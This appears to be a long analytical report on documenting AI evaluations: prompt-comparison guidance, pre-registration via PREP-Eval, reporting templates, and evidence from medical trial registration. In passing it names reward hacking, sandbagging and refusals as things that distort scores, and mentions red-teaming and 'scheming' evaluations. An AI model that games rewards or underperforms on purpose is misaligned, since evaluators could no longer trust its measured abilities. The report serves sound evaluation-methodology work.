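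Suppose the drug company's newer model scores 60% with a plain prompt and 80% with a detailed one, while the older model scores 70% with either. If the company's software can only use the plain prompt, the right comparison is between the plain-prompt scores, where the older model scores higher. If the company wants to know which model could do more with a suitable prompt, the answer is the newer one. But if the evaluator graded one model's answers more leniently, the comparison would be misleading for either purpose.

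The pilot's SQuAD2.0 scores differed because of how the institutes generated the answers, which the guidance allows. The GSM8K gap came partly from how they extracted the answers, so they were right to correct it. However, using the same grader doesn't always make scoring comparable. Singapore's automated judge did the same task in every language but was much less reliable in Japanese than in some others. Under the guidance, evaluators should check an automated judge against humans on a representative sample. For a multilingual test, that sample would presumably have to include every language.

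When evaluators revise their protocol, they should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Evaluators made several such changes during the joint tests.

| What changed | Why | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction and length limits in the GSM8K test | Institutes using similar methods got different scores | Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% |
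| A Python tool and a missing hostname in the UK's Claude test | Both were hindering the agent | Performance improved, but the report gives no figure |
| Instructions to the judges in the third exercise | They listed only ways to fail, and some successes counted as failures | No figure given |

Without the last column, a reader can see that the test changed but not whether the change affected the conclusion.

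The guidance covers only automated evaluations that already exist, mostly of what models can do. It excludes:

- building new evaluations and interpreting results;
- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards;
- agents, although much of the advice also applies to them;
- assessments that need specialist judgement;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task;
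- open-world evaluations, an emerging field.

Most of the Network's second and third exercises would fall outside this scope because they tested safeguards and agents. The Network's members plan to work on agents next.

### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance covers much of what the Network left out, including agents and safeguards. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which kind of claim they are testing and to choose a harness that suits that claim.

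| Claim | Recommended set-up |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably use |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand |
| Safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the relevant type of attacker, within a stated budget |

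This largely agrees with the Network's advice on prompts. For instance, GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tasks when the harness uses compaction, which preserves important context as the record of earlier steps grows. Testing the model in a standard harness without compaction would understate what it can do. On comparisons, OpenAI praises METR for reporting that it had changed its tasks and testing software, and then re-testing models under the new set-up.

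OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for five problems that can distort a score: reward hacking, refusals, contamination (the model has seen the answers or can look them up), broken tasks and sandbagging. It asks them to report the number of samples affected by refusals, and which apparent successes they disqualified and why. In its guidance, the Network asks for more detail about a test's history, including discarded settings and the effect of each revision, while OpenAI mostly asks about the final set-up and the checks on it.

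The company has an interest in how its models are tested. It asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent, which is reasonable because many customers use the models that way. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models. That suggestion needs more caution, because a harness built by one developer may suit that developer's models best, much as the UK and US agents may have favoured Claude.

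OpenAI's guidance doesn't settle how to test for misalignment or propensity either, so neither document helps much with the "scheming" evaluations that the UK institute had criticised.

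## How does a step-by-step protocol with pre-registration work?

A step-by-step protocol sets out what evaluators should decide, in what order, and what they should write down as they go. Carro and colleagues' protocol, PREP-Eval, adds pre-registration so that readers can compare the original plan with the final report. Carro and colleagues intend it for any kind of AI system, but think it will be most useful to small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations.

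Others had already recommended pre-registering AI evaluations, including tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported using pre-registration to speed up its work. But Carro and colleagues found few details on how to do it, which they try to supply with PREP-Eval.

### The six phases

PREP-Eval has six phases, divided into 18 tasks with checklists.

| Phase | What evaluators do | What they leave on record |
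|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, choose what to measure, take stock of resources and risks | Glossary, goals, success criteria, constraints, assumptions, contingency plans |
| 2. Evaluation design | Survey existing methods, choose one, specify the analysis | The alternatives, the reasons for the choice, the planned metrics and statistics |
| 3. Project plan | Draft a plan, circulate it for comment, register it | A time-stamped copy of everything so far |
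| 4. Data collection | Set up the test, run pilots, collect and clean the data | Changes made after pilots, model versions and settings, error messages, the data |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, run the planned analysis, check it | Exclusions, margins of error, any change to the analysis and the reason |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, review the process, decide what to do next, complete the registration | A final report that explains each deviation from the plan |

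In phase 1, the team records how its institution's priorities might shape the results and whether its expectations could bias the design. Evaluators rarely publish these records. An auditor would find them useful, although a developer with something to hide is unlikely to be candid in them.

In phase 4, evaluators can run small pilots and adjust the protocol, recording what they learned and what they changed. The drug company's evaluator would record the three prompts they tried and dropped in this phase. This requirement is similar to the International Network's rule on recording revisions.

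In Phase 5, evaluators first look at the data. They may then revise the planned analysis if they find something unexpected, provided they record why. This freedom is sensible because real data often contain surprises, but an evaluator who has already seen the scores could also choose a more flattering analysis. Readers would want to see both the original and the revised analysis, but the checklist doesn't explicitly require the team to report them together.

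Teams can go back to earlier phases. If nobody can find a suitable benchmark in phase 2, for example, they may have to rethink the goals from phase 1.

### Goals, objectives and the "estimator"

Carro and colleagues distinguish project goals from technical objectives. A project goal is the reason for the evaluation, such as a decision someone has to make. A technical objective is what the evaluators will measure to serve that goal, and how precisely.

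One of the paper's examples is a fictional comparison of an old and a new face recognition system for airports and train stations. The goal is to find out whether the new system is better in those places. The objectives are five measures of accuracy, broken down by race, gender and age. They include sensitivity (how often the system finds a face that is there) and specificity (how often it correctly reports that a face is absent).

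An evaluation can meet its objectives and still miss its goal. The authorities could measure all five quantities precisely on clear passport photos and learn little about blurred figures crossing a station at night. According to Carro and colleagues, many evaluators start by asking what to measure and never state the purpose clearly. Readers then cannot notice this kind of mismatch.

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from data. Carro and colleagues use the word more broadly for the main result of any evaluation, such as an average benchmark score, a model that predicts how a system will do on new tasks, or an estimate of risk. The common term helps interoperability a little, because a reader can ask what quantity any test estimates and how uncertain the estimate is.

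The idea makes the most difference to red-teaming. On this view, red-teamers should estimate the risk from the faults they find, based on each fault's probability and impact, instead of finding as many faults as possible. Suppose they find 40 ways to make a shop's chatbot rude and one way to make it reveal customers' addresses. The leaked addresses would probably account for most of the estimated risk, even though 40 of the 41 faults involve rudeness. However, the probabilities are hard to estimate because red-teamers look for unusual inputs that ordinary customers might never type.

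### The two registrations

Evaluators register twice. In task 3.2, they file the records from phases 1 to 3 in a time-stamped repository or a version control system, which keeps every dated version of a document. They can publish the plan or share it only with selected parties, such as a review board. In task 6.4, they file the final report alongside the plan and explain where the two differ. A reader can then check whether the headline measure is the one the team planned.

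Carro and colleagues call these two registrations the "desirable minimum". A team could also keep the whole record under version control. Or it could go quickly through the first three phases, register the plan, collect comments, and revise the plan before doing the full evaluation.

Some AI researchers already use software to connect a plan to its results. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes an experiment program that will not run if anyone has altered the committed plan. The researchers logged deviations in a file that they could add to but not edit. One of the 15 planned runs kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers committed to recording its result as missing if the run failed again, which it did.

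In one series of tests in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the run started 18 seconds after the researchers committed the rules, and the output file records which version of the rules applied. This is good evidence that the rules came first, but 18 seconds left no time for anyone to comment on the plan. The researchers also disclose that they drafted the plan for an earlier series after its run had started, but before they had read any of the results.

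### What PREP-Eval takes from other fields

PREP-Eval is modelled mainly on CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which a large consortium created in the late 1990s for projects that look for useful patterns in large datasets. CRISP-DM starts with the organisation's goals and breaks a project into phases and tasks, each with a documented output. PREP-Eval keeps this structure and CRISP-DM's checklists. Carro and colleagues describe CRISP-DM as still the gold standard for goal-oriented data science projects. Its long popularity suggests that teams find it practical, but doesn't necessarily mean that their projects turn out better.

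PREP-Eval needs more guidance on experimental design than CRISP-DM contains, because AI evaluators usually have to run experiments to generate their data, while data miners mostly analyse existing data.

Carro and colleagues take from software testing the practice of analysing requirements and planning before running any tests. Software testers can usually check a program against a specification and mark each test as a pass or fail, but AI evaluators often have no specification, and a request such as "draw a castle" has no single right answer. The idea of repeated rounds comes partly from cybersecurity, where red teams probe a system again and again.

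Pre-registration comes from the experimental sciences, where researchers write a plan that sets out their hypotheses, methods and analysis. In some cases, peer reviewers comment on the plan and ask for changes before the study begins.

### A worked plan: a customer-service agent

Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to five published studies, which they reconstructed afterwards, and to the fictional face recognition comparison. In one of the five studies, students at Tsinghua University tested CHOPS, a customer-service agent they had built. A classifier sorts each question, an executor answers it or proposes an operation, and a verifier accepts or rejects the result. The reconstruction covers phases 1 to 3.

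| Part of the plan | Reconstructed entry |
|---|---|
| Project goal | Find out how well CHOPS performs, and whether language models can support or replace human customer service |
| Technical objectives | Accuracy on instructions, accuracy on questions about guide files, and the number of characters read and written per question |
| Systems compared | An executor based on GPT-4; GPT-3.5 with 1, 4 or 16 votes per answer; and two versions of CHOPS |
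| Data | Real questions put to a physics education nonprofit, plus additions by people and language models, translated from Chinese |
| Grading | GPT-4, combined with human checks |
| Schedule | 22 weeks, which is a guess by Carro and colleagues |

An outside reader could raise several concerns about this plan before the test began. GPT-4 would help grade the answers, including those from a version of CHOPS that uses GPT-4 as its executor. The plan lists a grader from a different model family as an alternative but gives no reason for rejecting it. The estimator entry includes the agent's limit of five retries per question but no margin of error.

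The team also plans to consider a follow-up study of how much each component contributes "if the experiment yields meaningful results". The team hasn't defined "meaningful", so it could decide what counts after seeing the scores. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) would fix this by having researchers write such rules as numbers. For example, they might commit to giving the model 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

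The students didn't register a plan, and the reconstruction contains no deviation, so this example of one is invented. Suppose the team registers a plan to score every system on all 200 questions. After seeing the scores, the team decides that the translation garbled 20 of the questions and drops them.

| Questions counted | CHOPS | Rival system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, as planned | 170 correct (85.0%) | 168 correct (84.0%) | 1.0 points |
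| The remaining 180 | 165 correct (91.7%) | 153 correct (85.0%) | 6.7 points |

Someone who saw only a final report on 180 questions would think CHOPS was well ahead. If they also had the registration, they could see that 20 questions were missing and look for the explanation.

The exclusion might still be right, because garbled questions make a poor test. But the rival system answered 15 of the 20 correctly and CHOPS answered only five, which is surprising if the questions were unintelligible. Readers also need to know whether the person who judged the translations had already seen the scores. The team could resolve much of this doubt by reporting both rows of the table and releasing the 20 questions.

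*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) gives an example from an experiment with 60 training runs. The researchers had planned not to evaluate any run until all 60 had finished, but their software evaluated each one as it was completed. They had therefore seen outcomes before they corrected a denominator in the plan's records from 1,224 to 2,448 and reached their verdict. They report both problems and accept that the intended protection against early results failed. Readers can take this into account, but some of the logs needed to check the work are missing.

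### A published study with missing records

Another reconstruction covers a 2025 study by Ruta Binkyte of fairness between AI agents. Agent A proposes how to divide ten tokens, and Agent B rates how fairly A has behaved and accepts or rejects the offer. Binkyte varied A's manner (respectful or dismissive), its explanation (clear or vague), the setting (collaborative or competitive) and the split (5–5, 6–4 or 7–3). This gives 24 scenarios, each run five times, for a total of 120 runs.

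The published paper documents the design fairly well. It gives both agents' temperatures and explains that Agent B's is slightly lower to make its ratings more stable. Carro and colleagues could not find several other records:

- a registered plan or a timetable;
- a threshold for statistical significance;
- the accuracy that would count as success for two models trained to predict whether B accepts;
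- any description of data cleaning, exploratory analysis or changes to the analysis;
- lessons learned or recommended changes.

The gaps are hard to interpret because Binkyte may have had no data to clean, or may have cleaned some without mentioning it. With five runs per scenario, discarding even one could matter. If Agent B accepted three offers out of five, the acceptance rate is 60%, but discarding one rejection as malformed would raise it to 75%.

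Carro and colleagues conclude that the study met all four of its goals, but one goal was to provide "insights" into how different kinds of fairness interact, which almost any result would do. Registering a threshold in advance would have made success more informative.

The paper also reconstructs the plan for a 2023 red-teaming study. The plan's target was to make GPT-3 produce false statements more than 70% of the time, and the result was 74%. Carro and colleagues wrote the plan years later, so it can't show whether anyone chose 70% before seeing the result. The result also comes from only 100 prompts, so its standard error is about four percentage points and the true rate could easily be below the target.

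These reconstructions cover only what the original papers contain, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misread some details. The original researchers may well have kept fuller notes.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has much more experience with registration than AI does. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers who use it have to name their main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that a US government institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease.

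| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If none of these were among the two successful trials, researchers who were free to pick their main outcome afterwards could have reported success in 14 of the 25, or 56%, which is almost exactly the earlier rate. The same problem arises when an evaluator makes 20 comparisons and publishes the best one.

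But every trial from 2000 onwards was registered and none of the earlier ones were, so Kaplan and Irvin can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment helps, and the funding institute had become more involved in running the trials. They checked whether newer trials had compared drugs with stronger alternatives, and found that the share using a placebo had barely changed (60% before and 64% after). They don't claim that registration caused the fall in positive results, and they probably couldn't have shown that with only 55 trials.

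Researchers have also been slow to register. The systematic review *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials. It estimated that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Nearly half still had none, although many major journals had started to require advance registration years earlier.

Psychology turned to pre-registration after many of its findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The project did not test whether pre-registration solves this problem. Vaccaro considers the early evidence on that question encouraging, because pre-registered studies have reported smaller effects and more null results. But many psychologists choose whether to pre-register, so the ones who do may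 be more careful researchers anyway.

Registration also works only if someone compares the plan with the report. A researcher could register one main outcome and report a different one without mentioning the change. Readers who saw the word "pre-registered" and didn't check would trust the result more than they should.

### Can evaluators run the test first and file the plan later?

For AI evaluation, the most serious objection to pre-registration is probably that evaluators can run their tests before registering a plan. A medical researcher cannot secretly run a large trial first, but an evaluator can test a language model in minutes for very little money. The evaluator could try hundreds of set-ups, find one that gives the desired result, and register it as the plan. The time stamp would be genuine, and the final report would contain no deviations from the plan.

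Vaccaro shows how much an evaluator could gain from this. A simulation covered 2,430 versions of a test for whether language models show anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant starting number pulls an estimate towards it. The versions used different models, prompts and rules for handling outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present them as a check on the finding.

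Vaccaro argues that cheap testing makes pre-registration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Some researchers think it makes pre-registration pointless, since anyone who doubts a result can run the test again. But publishing the code only lets other people repeat the version that worked. They can't see the ones that didn't, and reviewers with tight deadlines are unlikely to try hundreds of alternatives themselves.

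Carro and colleagues suggest that evaluators register their plans publicly and invite comments. If an oversight body or auditor asks for even a small change, an evaluator who has already finished the test has to run it again or explain why they refused. Vaccaro wants researchers to confirm that data collection hasn't begun, and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the plan. Trying 15 prompts isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it. A dishonest evaluator could lie on both points, but the false statements would be on record.

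Evaluators should also state which step of the study the registration's time stamp precedes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, has a registered plan and a list of deviations from it. The paper reports that the plan was registered before the manuscript was posted, which is a weaker assurance than registration before any data was collected.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter solution. Researchers develop their method on existing models, register it, and then run the final test on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't tune the method to that model in advance.

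Thomas and colleagues tried this with 20 models and 11 set-ups, on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, the models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which should contain none. In the other, the models judged from food diaries which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, the finding did not recur on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The team then registered its own experiment and repeated it on a newly released model, where six of seven false findings disappeared.

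The diary figure may be somewhat too favorable. Thomas and colleagues used 100 pairs of diaries and counted a false finding when a model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. A model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Some of the false findings may therefore have been due to chance, and those would often have disappeared on a second try with any model.

Auditors usually can't wait for the next model, because they need to know about the current one. But an outside evaluator who tests a model before its release could register a plan before the developer grants access. That would give much the same protection, as long as the developer hadn't already shared an earlier version.

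### Work, exploration and poor fit

A common complaint is that pre-registration takes too much work at the start. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators would have to do most of this work later anyway, and that it is better to find problems before paying for data.

A reviewer might catch two problems in the proposal's own face recognition example. The plan calls for 1,000 hours of video with one snapshot per second, and gives the total as 360,000 snapshots. The correct total is 3.6 million, which could affect storage and computing costs. The plan also requires an error below 1% in every subgroup, but each of its 150 combinations of gender, age and race contains only ten faces, so one person whom the system never recognises could raise a group's error rate by roughly ten percentage points. The schedule allows two weeks for outside comments before data collection starts, so the team could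 fix both problems before spending most of its $100,000 budget.

Carro and colleagues accept that keeping records throughout an evaluation costs more than writing a report at the end. They expect teams to recover part of the cost by reusing materials and wasting less money on badly designed tests, but they don't estimate how much.

Another worry is that a fixed plan will discourage exploration. Unplanned testing has produced some important findings about AI, and evaluators shouldn't ignore a dangerous behaviour because nobody predicted it. PREP-Eval lets them explore as much as they like, provided they say which analyses they planned and which they added. Vaccaro suggests confirming a surprising result in a separate registered study. This seems reasonable for research, but a safety team that finds something alarming should report it before writing a new plan.

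A pre-registered plan can also commit researchers to the wrong choices. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when researchers only want good predictions. It adds that pre-registration doesn't guarantee construct validity.

Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for rushed work, routine tests, or purely exploratory analysis. They also consider it a poor fit for human uplift studies, because psychology and the social sciences already have better-suited methods. They think it is most valuable when the results will serve as evidence, as in audits or high-stakes decisions.

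An evaluation can be both high-stakes and rushed. A developer might test a new model for dangerous abilities in the last week before release, when staff have the least time to write the registered plan a regulator would most want. A developer that runs similar tests on every model could perhaps register a general plan once, then file only the changes for each release. That would take much less time and make a late change to the scoring easier to spot.

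### Has anyone shown that it works?

Carro and colleagues show that PREP-Eval can describe a range of evaluations, but they don't measure whether it improves them. None of the five real studies they applied it to had registered a plan or followed the protocol. They refined PREP-Eval by applying it to these and other cases and by consulting experts, which is a sensible way to design a protocol but doesn't test its benefits. A better test might be to give some teams the protocol and others an ordinary reporting template to complete after their evaluations, then see which records help auditors find more planted errors.

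PREP-Eval shows little sign of uptake so far. Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe the *PREP-Eval v1.0* manuscript as under review and name no outside teams that have used the protocol. They still plan to build a repository of sample evaluations. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) recommended PREP-Eval to organisations that don't know how to start an evaluation, but two of the newsletter's contributors also co-wrote the protocol.

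Some AI researchers pre-register their work by other means, as several of the studies above show. *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a tool that would make such commitments checkable, notes that NIST's January draft compares setting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. The pitch describes adoption of checkable commitments as close to zero. Its author has an interest in emphasizing low adoption, but the empty pre-registration field in the Evaluation Cards corpus also suggests it.

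## What do reporting templates capture after the fact, and what do they miss?

A reporting template is a fixed list of questions or fields that evaluators fill in when they report an evaluation, usually after finishing it. Researchers published five prominent ones between April 2025 and June 2026. Together they cover the final set-up and scores fairly well, but they capture much less of the process that led to them. None has a direct question about tests that evaluators ran but did not report.

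Templates are attractive because evaluators can fill one in without changing how they work, whereas they have to start using a protocol such as PREP-Eval before the evaluation begins.

### What each template covers

The five templates describe different things, so they compete less than their similar names suggest.

Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues published in April 2025, covers the circumstances of an evaluation. They read 25 papers on auditing and evaluation, scored how strongly each paper recommended each kind of information, and refined their list through interviews. The template has three principles that apply throughout: evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. It also has six features:

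- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background, anonymised if necessary.
- **What:** the goal, the parts of the system tested, and the changes that would make the findings out of date.
- **How:** the procedure and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources:** what the auditors could see, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity:** how the auditors were chosen and paid.
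- **Review:** who checked the work independently, and how readers can send corrections.

Developers can add this information to an existing system card instead of writing a separate document.

Stating assumptions was a central argument in 23 of the 25 papers. Integrity was central in only eight, and 14 didn't mention it. The published reports that scored almost nothing on integrity therefore shared this gap with much of the research literature.

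*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and more detailed. It sets out what a developer's model report should include about each benchmark test of chemical or biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Developers can use STREAM as a three-page form, and outsiders can use it to grade reports. Its questions cover the threat the test relates to, grading, elicitation, results, the human baseline and interpretation.

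For its report on o3, OpenAI changed the questions in ProtocolQA, a laboratory-protocol benchmark, from multiple choice to open-ended. This probably made the test more realistic, but a reader who looked up the original benchmark would have misunderstood the score unless OpenAI had described the change.

STREAM's most unusual questions are about how developers interpret their results. Under STREAM, developers should report what results would have shown their conclusion to be wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also report any notable disagreements about what the results meant, and how long staff had to consider the results before deployment. A reader who learns that staff had two days would probably be more cautious about a reassuring conclusion. These questions are about process, and developers can answer all of them afterwards.

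Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a much shorter format in *EvalCards*. They surveyed recent research and found evaluation details scattered across papers, appendices, code repositories and blog posts. An EvalCard is a brief summary that the developer displays wherever people can find the model. It lists the languages and types of input tested and, for each benchmark, the ability it is supposed to measure, the metric, the style of prompt and the score. It also has space for footnotes.

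Dhar and colleagues' sample card for OLMo 2, an openly available language model, lists ten benchmarks. Each should have a "zero-shot" score, meaning one obtained without worked examples in the prompt, so that readers can compare models on a common basis, but six have none. The only safety entry is a score of 80.6 with no metric, and according to a footnote, the test combines six datasets. Dhar and colleagues report that they struggled to find consistent details for their sample cards, so the blanks mostly reflect gaps in the available information, which a template can't fill.

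Eval Factsheets, from Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, describes the test itself. The team, who work at Meta, analysed hundreds of existing evaluations of language, vision, speech and other systems. They arrived at 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, in five dimensions:

- **Context:** who made the evaluation, when and why.
- **Scope:** what it measures.
- **Structure:** where its data came from and how they are organised.
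- **Method:** who or what judges the answers, and how the test runs.
- **Alignment:** how reliable, valid and robust it is.

Stating a benchmark's purpose is particularly useful because a benchmark that gives engineers quick feedback during training may be poor evidence for a decision to release a model. But a factsheet mainly describes a benchmark as designed, so two evaluators could run the benchmark with quite different prompts and both cite the same factsheet.

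### The checklist behind Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards is designed to combine information about the benchmark, the run and the model in one record. It is a separate project from EvalCards, although the two share an author.

Reuel and colleagues began with a preregistered systematic review. They screened 748 papers, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations. Two reviewers classified each recommendation independently, with very high agreement. The team then compared the results with seven existing frameworks and arranged the recommendations into five stages: design, before execution, execution, lifecycle, and reporting and publication.

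This is the most systematic derivation of the five, but the experts who suggested papers probably had a lot of influence on it. All 27 of their suggestions passed the first screening, compared with only 42 of the 612 papers from the largest database search. The 52 papers include Audit Cards and STREAM, so any agreement with those templates isn't independent confirmation. The review also left out the newer literature on testing agents. A count of recommendations shows what researchers consider important, which may differ from what helps a reader catch a mistake. Of the 730 recommendations, 44% concerned reporting and transparency, while 2% concerned the tools used to run tests.

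The review produced a 32-item checklist that covers much more than the public card. Under the checklist, evaluators register their design before they build the test and their protocol before they run it. They keep tuning questions separate from those used for the final score, run pilots, and document any changes made during the run. The card leaves out most of these steps.

### One evaluation in every template

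Suppose a developer pays a laboratory to test a new language model's knowledge of virology. The laboratory uses three sets of questions but reports only one, which has 200 questions. It tries 12 prompts on that set and keeps one. Partway through, it tightens the grading rule, which lowers the score. The model's final score is 45%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 50% for human experts.

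The table is based on each template's main fields. "Yes" means the template has a field for the information, and "partly" means it has a field for something related.

| Template | Who paid | Dropped tests | Prompt tuning | Change of grading rule | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| STREAM | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| EvalCards | No | No | Partly | No | No |
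| Eval Factsheets | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Evaluation Cards: public card | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes, but optional |
| Evaluation Cards: full checklist | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Audit Cards has a clear place to record that the developer paid the laboratory. The public Evaluation Card would correctly list the laboratory as a third party, but a reader wouldn't learn about the payment.

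Most templates record the final prompt, or at least its style, but leave out the 11 prompts that the laboratory rejected. STREAM does somewhat better because it covers elicitation in detail and includes results from alternative testing conditions. A laboratory might mention the new grading rule when answering STREAM's question about how evaluators created the grading criteria, but it could also answer without saying that the rule had changed.

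The model's score is less than one and a half standard errors below the experts' score, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On an EvalCard, however, the model would simply look less capable.

Dropped tests are the hardest to capture because evaluators fill in these forms only for the tests they report. The full checklist comes closest to capturing them, since it covers the rules for excluding tasks and how evaluators dealt with multiple comparisons. A list of every test the laboratory ran on the model would show them more directly, but it would have to cover the whole project instead of a single result.

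A conscientious laboratory could disclose all of this in a footnote or a limitations section. Template questions matter more for evaluators who are forgetful or reluctant, and reluctant evaluators can more easily omit the information when the template has no question about it.

### Can a completed form make weak work look sound?

Carro and colleagues accept that Eval Factsheets solves some problems, but they are referring to this template when they warn that factsheets can "wash" questionable practices.

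The virology laboratory could complete an Eval Factsheet truthfully, and its report would look more professional than one without a factsheet. The laboratory could also explain that it chose one set of questions over the other two because those questions were closest to real laboratory work. That might be true, but the laboratory might have thought of this reason only after seeing that the model scored higher on the other two sets. A plan filed before testing would help readers tell whether the reason came before the results.

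But Carro and colleagues don't give an example of a factsheet that had this effect. The template was new when they wrote, so there may have been few completed factsheets to examine. Their argument shows that the problem is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

Most people who design templates share the worry that readers will mistake a completed form for good work. Reuel and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and it is part of the reason they don't give their cards grades or pass marks. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a regulator with incomplete or flattering disclosures. These precautions are sensible, but a busy reader may still assume that a full form means the work was good.

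Reuel and colleagues leave most process decisions to linked systems, such as pre-registration, because they expect evaluators to avoid a form full of fields that published material can't fill. Their evidence for this is thin. They give a single citation for the claim that evaluators haven't widely adopted earlier forms, yet in the same paper they refer to the "wide adoption" of Model Cards, a 2019 form for describing AI models. McCaslin and colleagues also describe model cards as the most widely adopted effort of this kind. Developers evidently will fill in a form once it becomes customary, though often briefly. Long forms may plausibly put people off, but nobody has shown that a handful of process questions would.

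Their software solves part of the problem by filling in the cards automatically. Interviewees who tried the cards were generally positive, and one described the time saved as "huge". However, the team recruited interviewees through its own networks and still plans more systematic usability tests. The interviews were also mostly about reading evaluation results, so they are little evidence of what evaluators would be willing to write down.

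The bigger difficulty is that there are almost no links to process records, as the empty pre-registration field in the June corpus showed. Reuel and colleagues list connections to PREP-Eval and Audit Cards as future work, once those systems are in place. The division of labour makes sense in principle, but at that point only the half covering results was working.

The two sides are closer than the word "wash" suggests. Anka Reuel co-wrote Audit Cards, Evaluation Cards and PREP-Eval. Carro and colleagues present their protocol as a complement to factsheets, and the 32-item checklist includes registration both before building a test and before running it. The two sides disagree mainly about where the process record should go, and perhaps about how much harm a reporting form can do without that record.

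### What reporting checklists did for medicine

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a similar checklist for reporting randomised medical trials, and many journals endorse it. Researchers use it after the fact, when they write up their results, but the 2010 version also covers parts of the process, including who funded the trial, where they registered it, and any changes to its methods or outcomes after it began, with reasons. An AI template could include similar questions without becoming a full protocol.

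A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) used 50 evaluations of CONSORT, covering 16,604 trials, to compare journals that endorsed the checklist with journals that did not. The endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, although the difference was statistically significant on only five.

The largest difference was in the reporting of allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will receive. Without this basic safeguard, a doctor might steer sicker patients away from the new drug. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials described it adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere, so more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still lacked an adequate description.

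The comparison can't show how much of the difference CONSORT caused. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have better editors and attract more careful researchers, and only four of the review's 53 publications reported adjusting for such factors.

A randomised trial of a reporting checklist for animal research was less encouraging. In the IICARus trial (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), the journal *PLOS ONE* required a completed ARRIVE checklist for some manuscripts, chosen at random, and handled the others as usual. None of the 762 accepted manuscripts, in either group, complied fully with the ARRIVE guidelines. Only one item clearly improved. Reporting of how researchers housed and cared for the animals was adequate in 74% of manuscripts with the checklist requirement, compared with 52% of those without it.

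This experiment tested a requirement to submit the form. The journal's editors did not systematically check the answers against the manuscripts, so stricter enforcement might have worked better. Still, the experiment suggests that people can complete a checklist without changing much in the report it is meant to improve.

Evidence about changes of plan is the most relevant to the dispute between Carro and Reuel. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined 67 trials published in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, and compared the outcomes in each article with those in the trial's registry entry or its protocol from before the trial began.

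| What the team checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned main outcomes correctly reported | 76% on average |
| Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | 55% on average |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 5.4 per trial on average |
| Trials with discrepancies that called for a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

Some editors and researchers disputed the team's judgements, and not every discrepancy would have changed a trial's conclusion. But authors in these journals often did not disclose changes to their outcomes, although CONSORT already required it. The team could find the changes only because an earlier record existed. Even then, the journals declined to publish most of the letters.

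### What this means for AI templates

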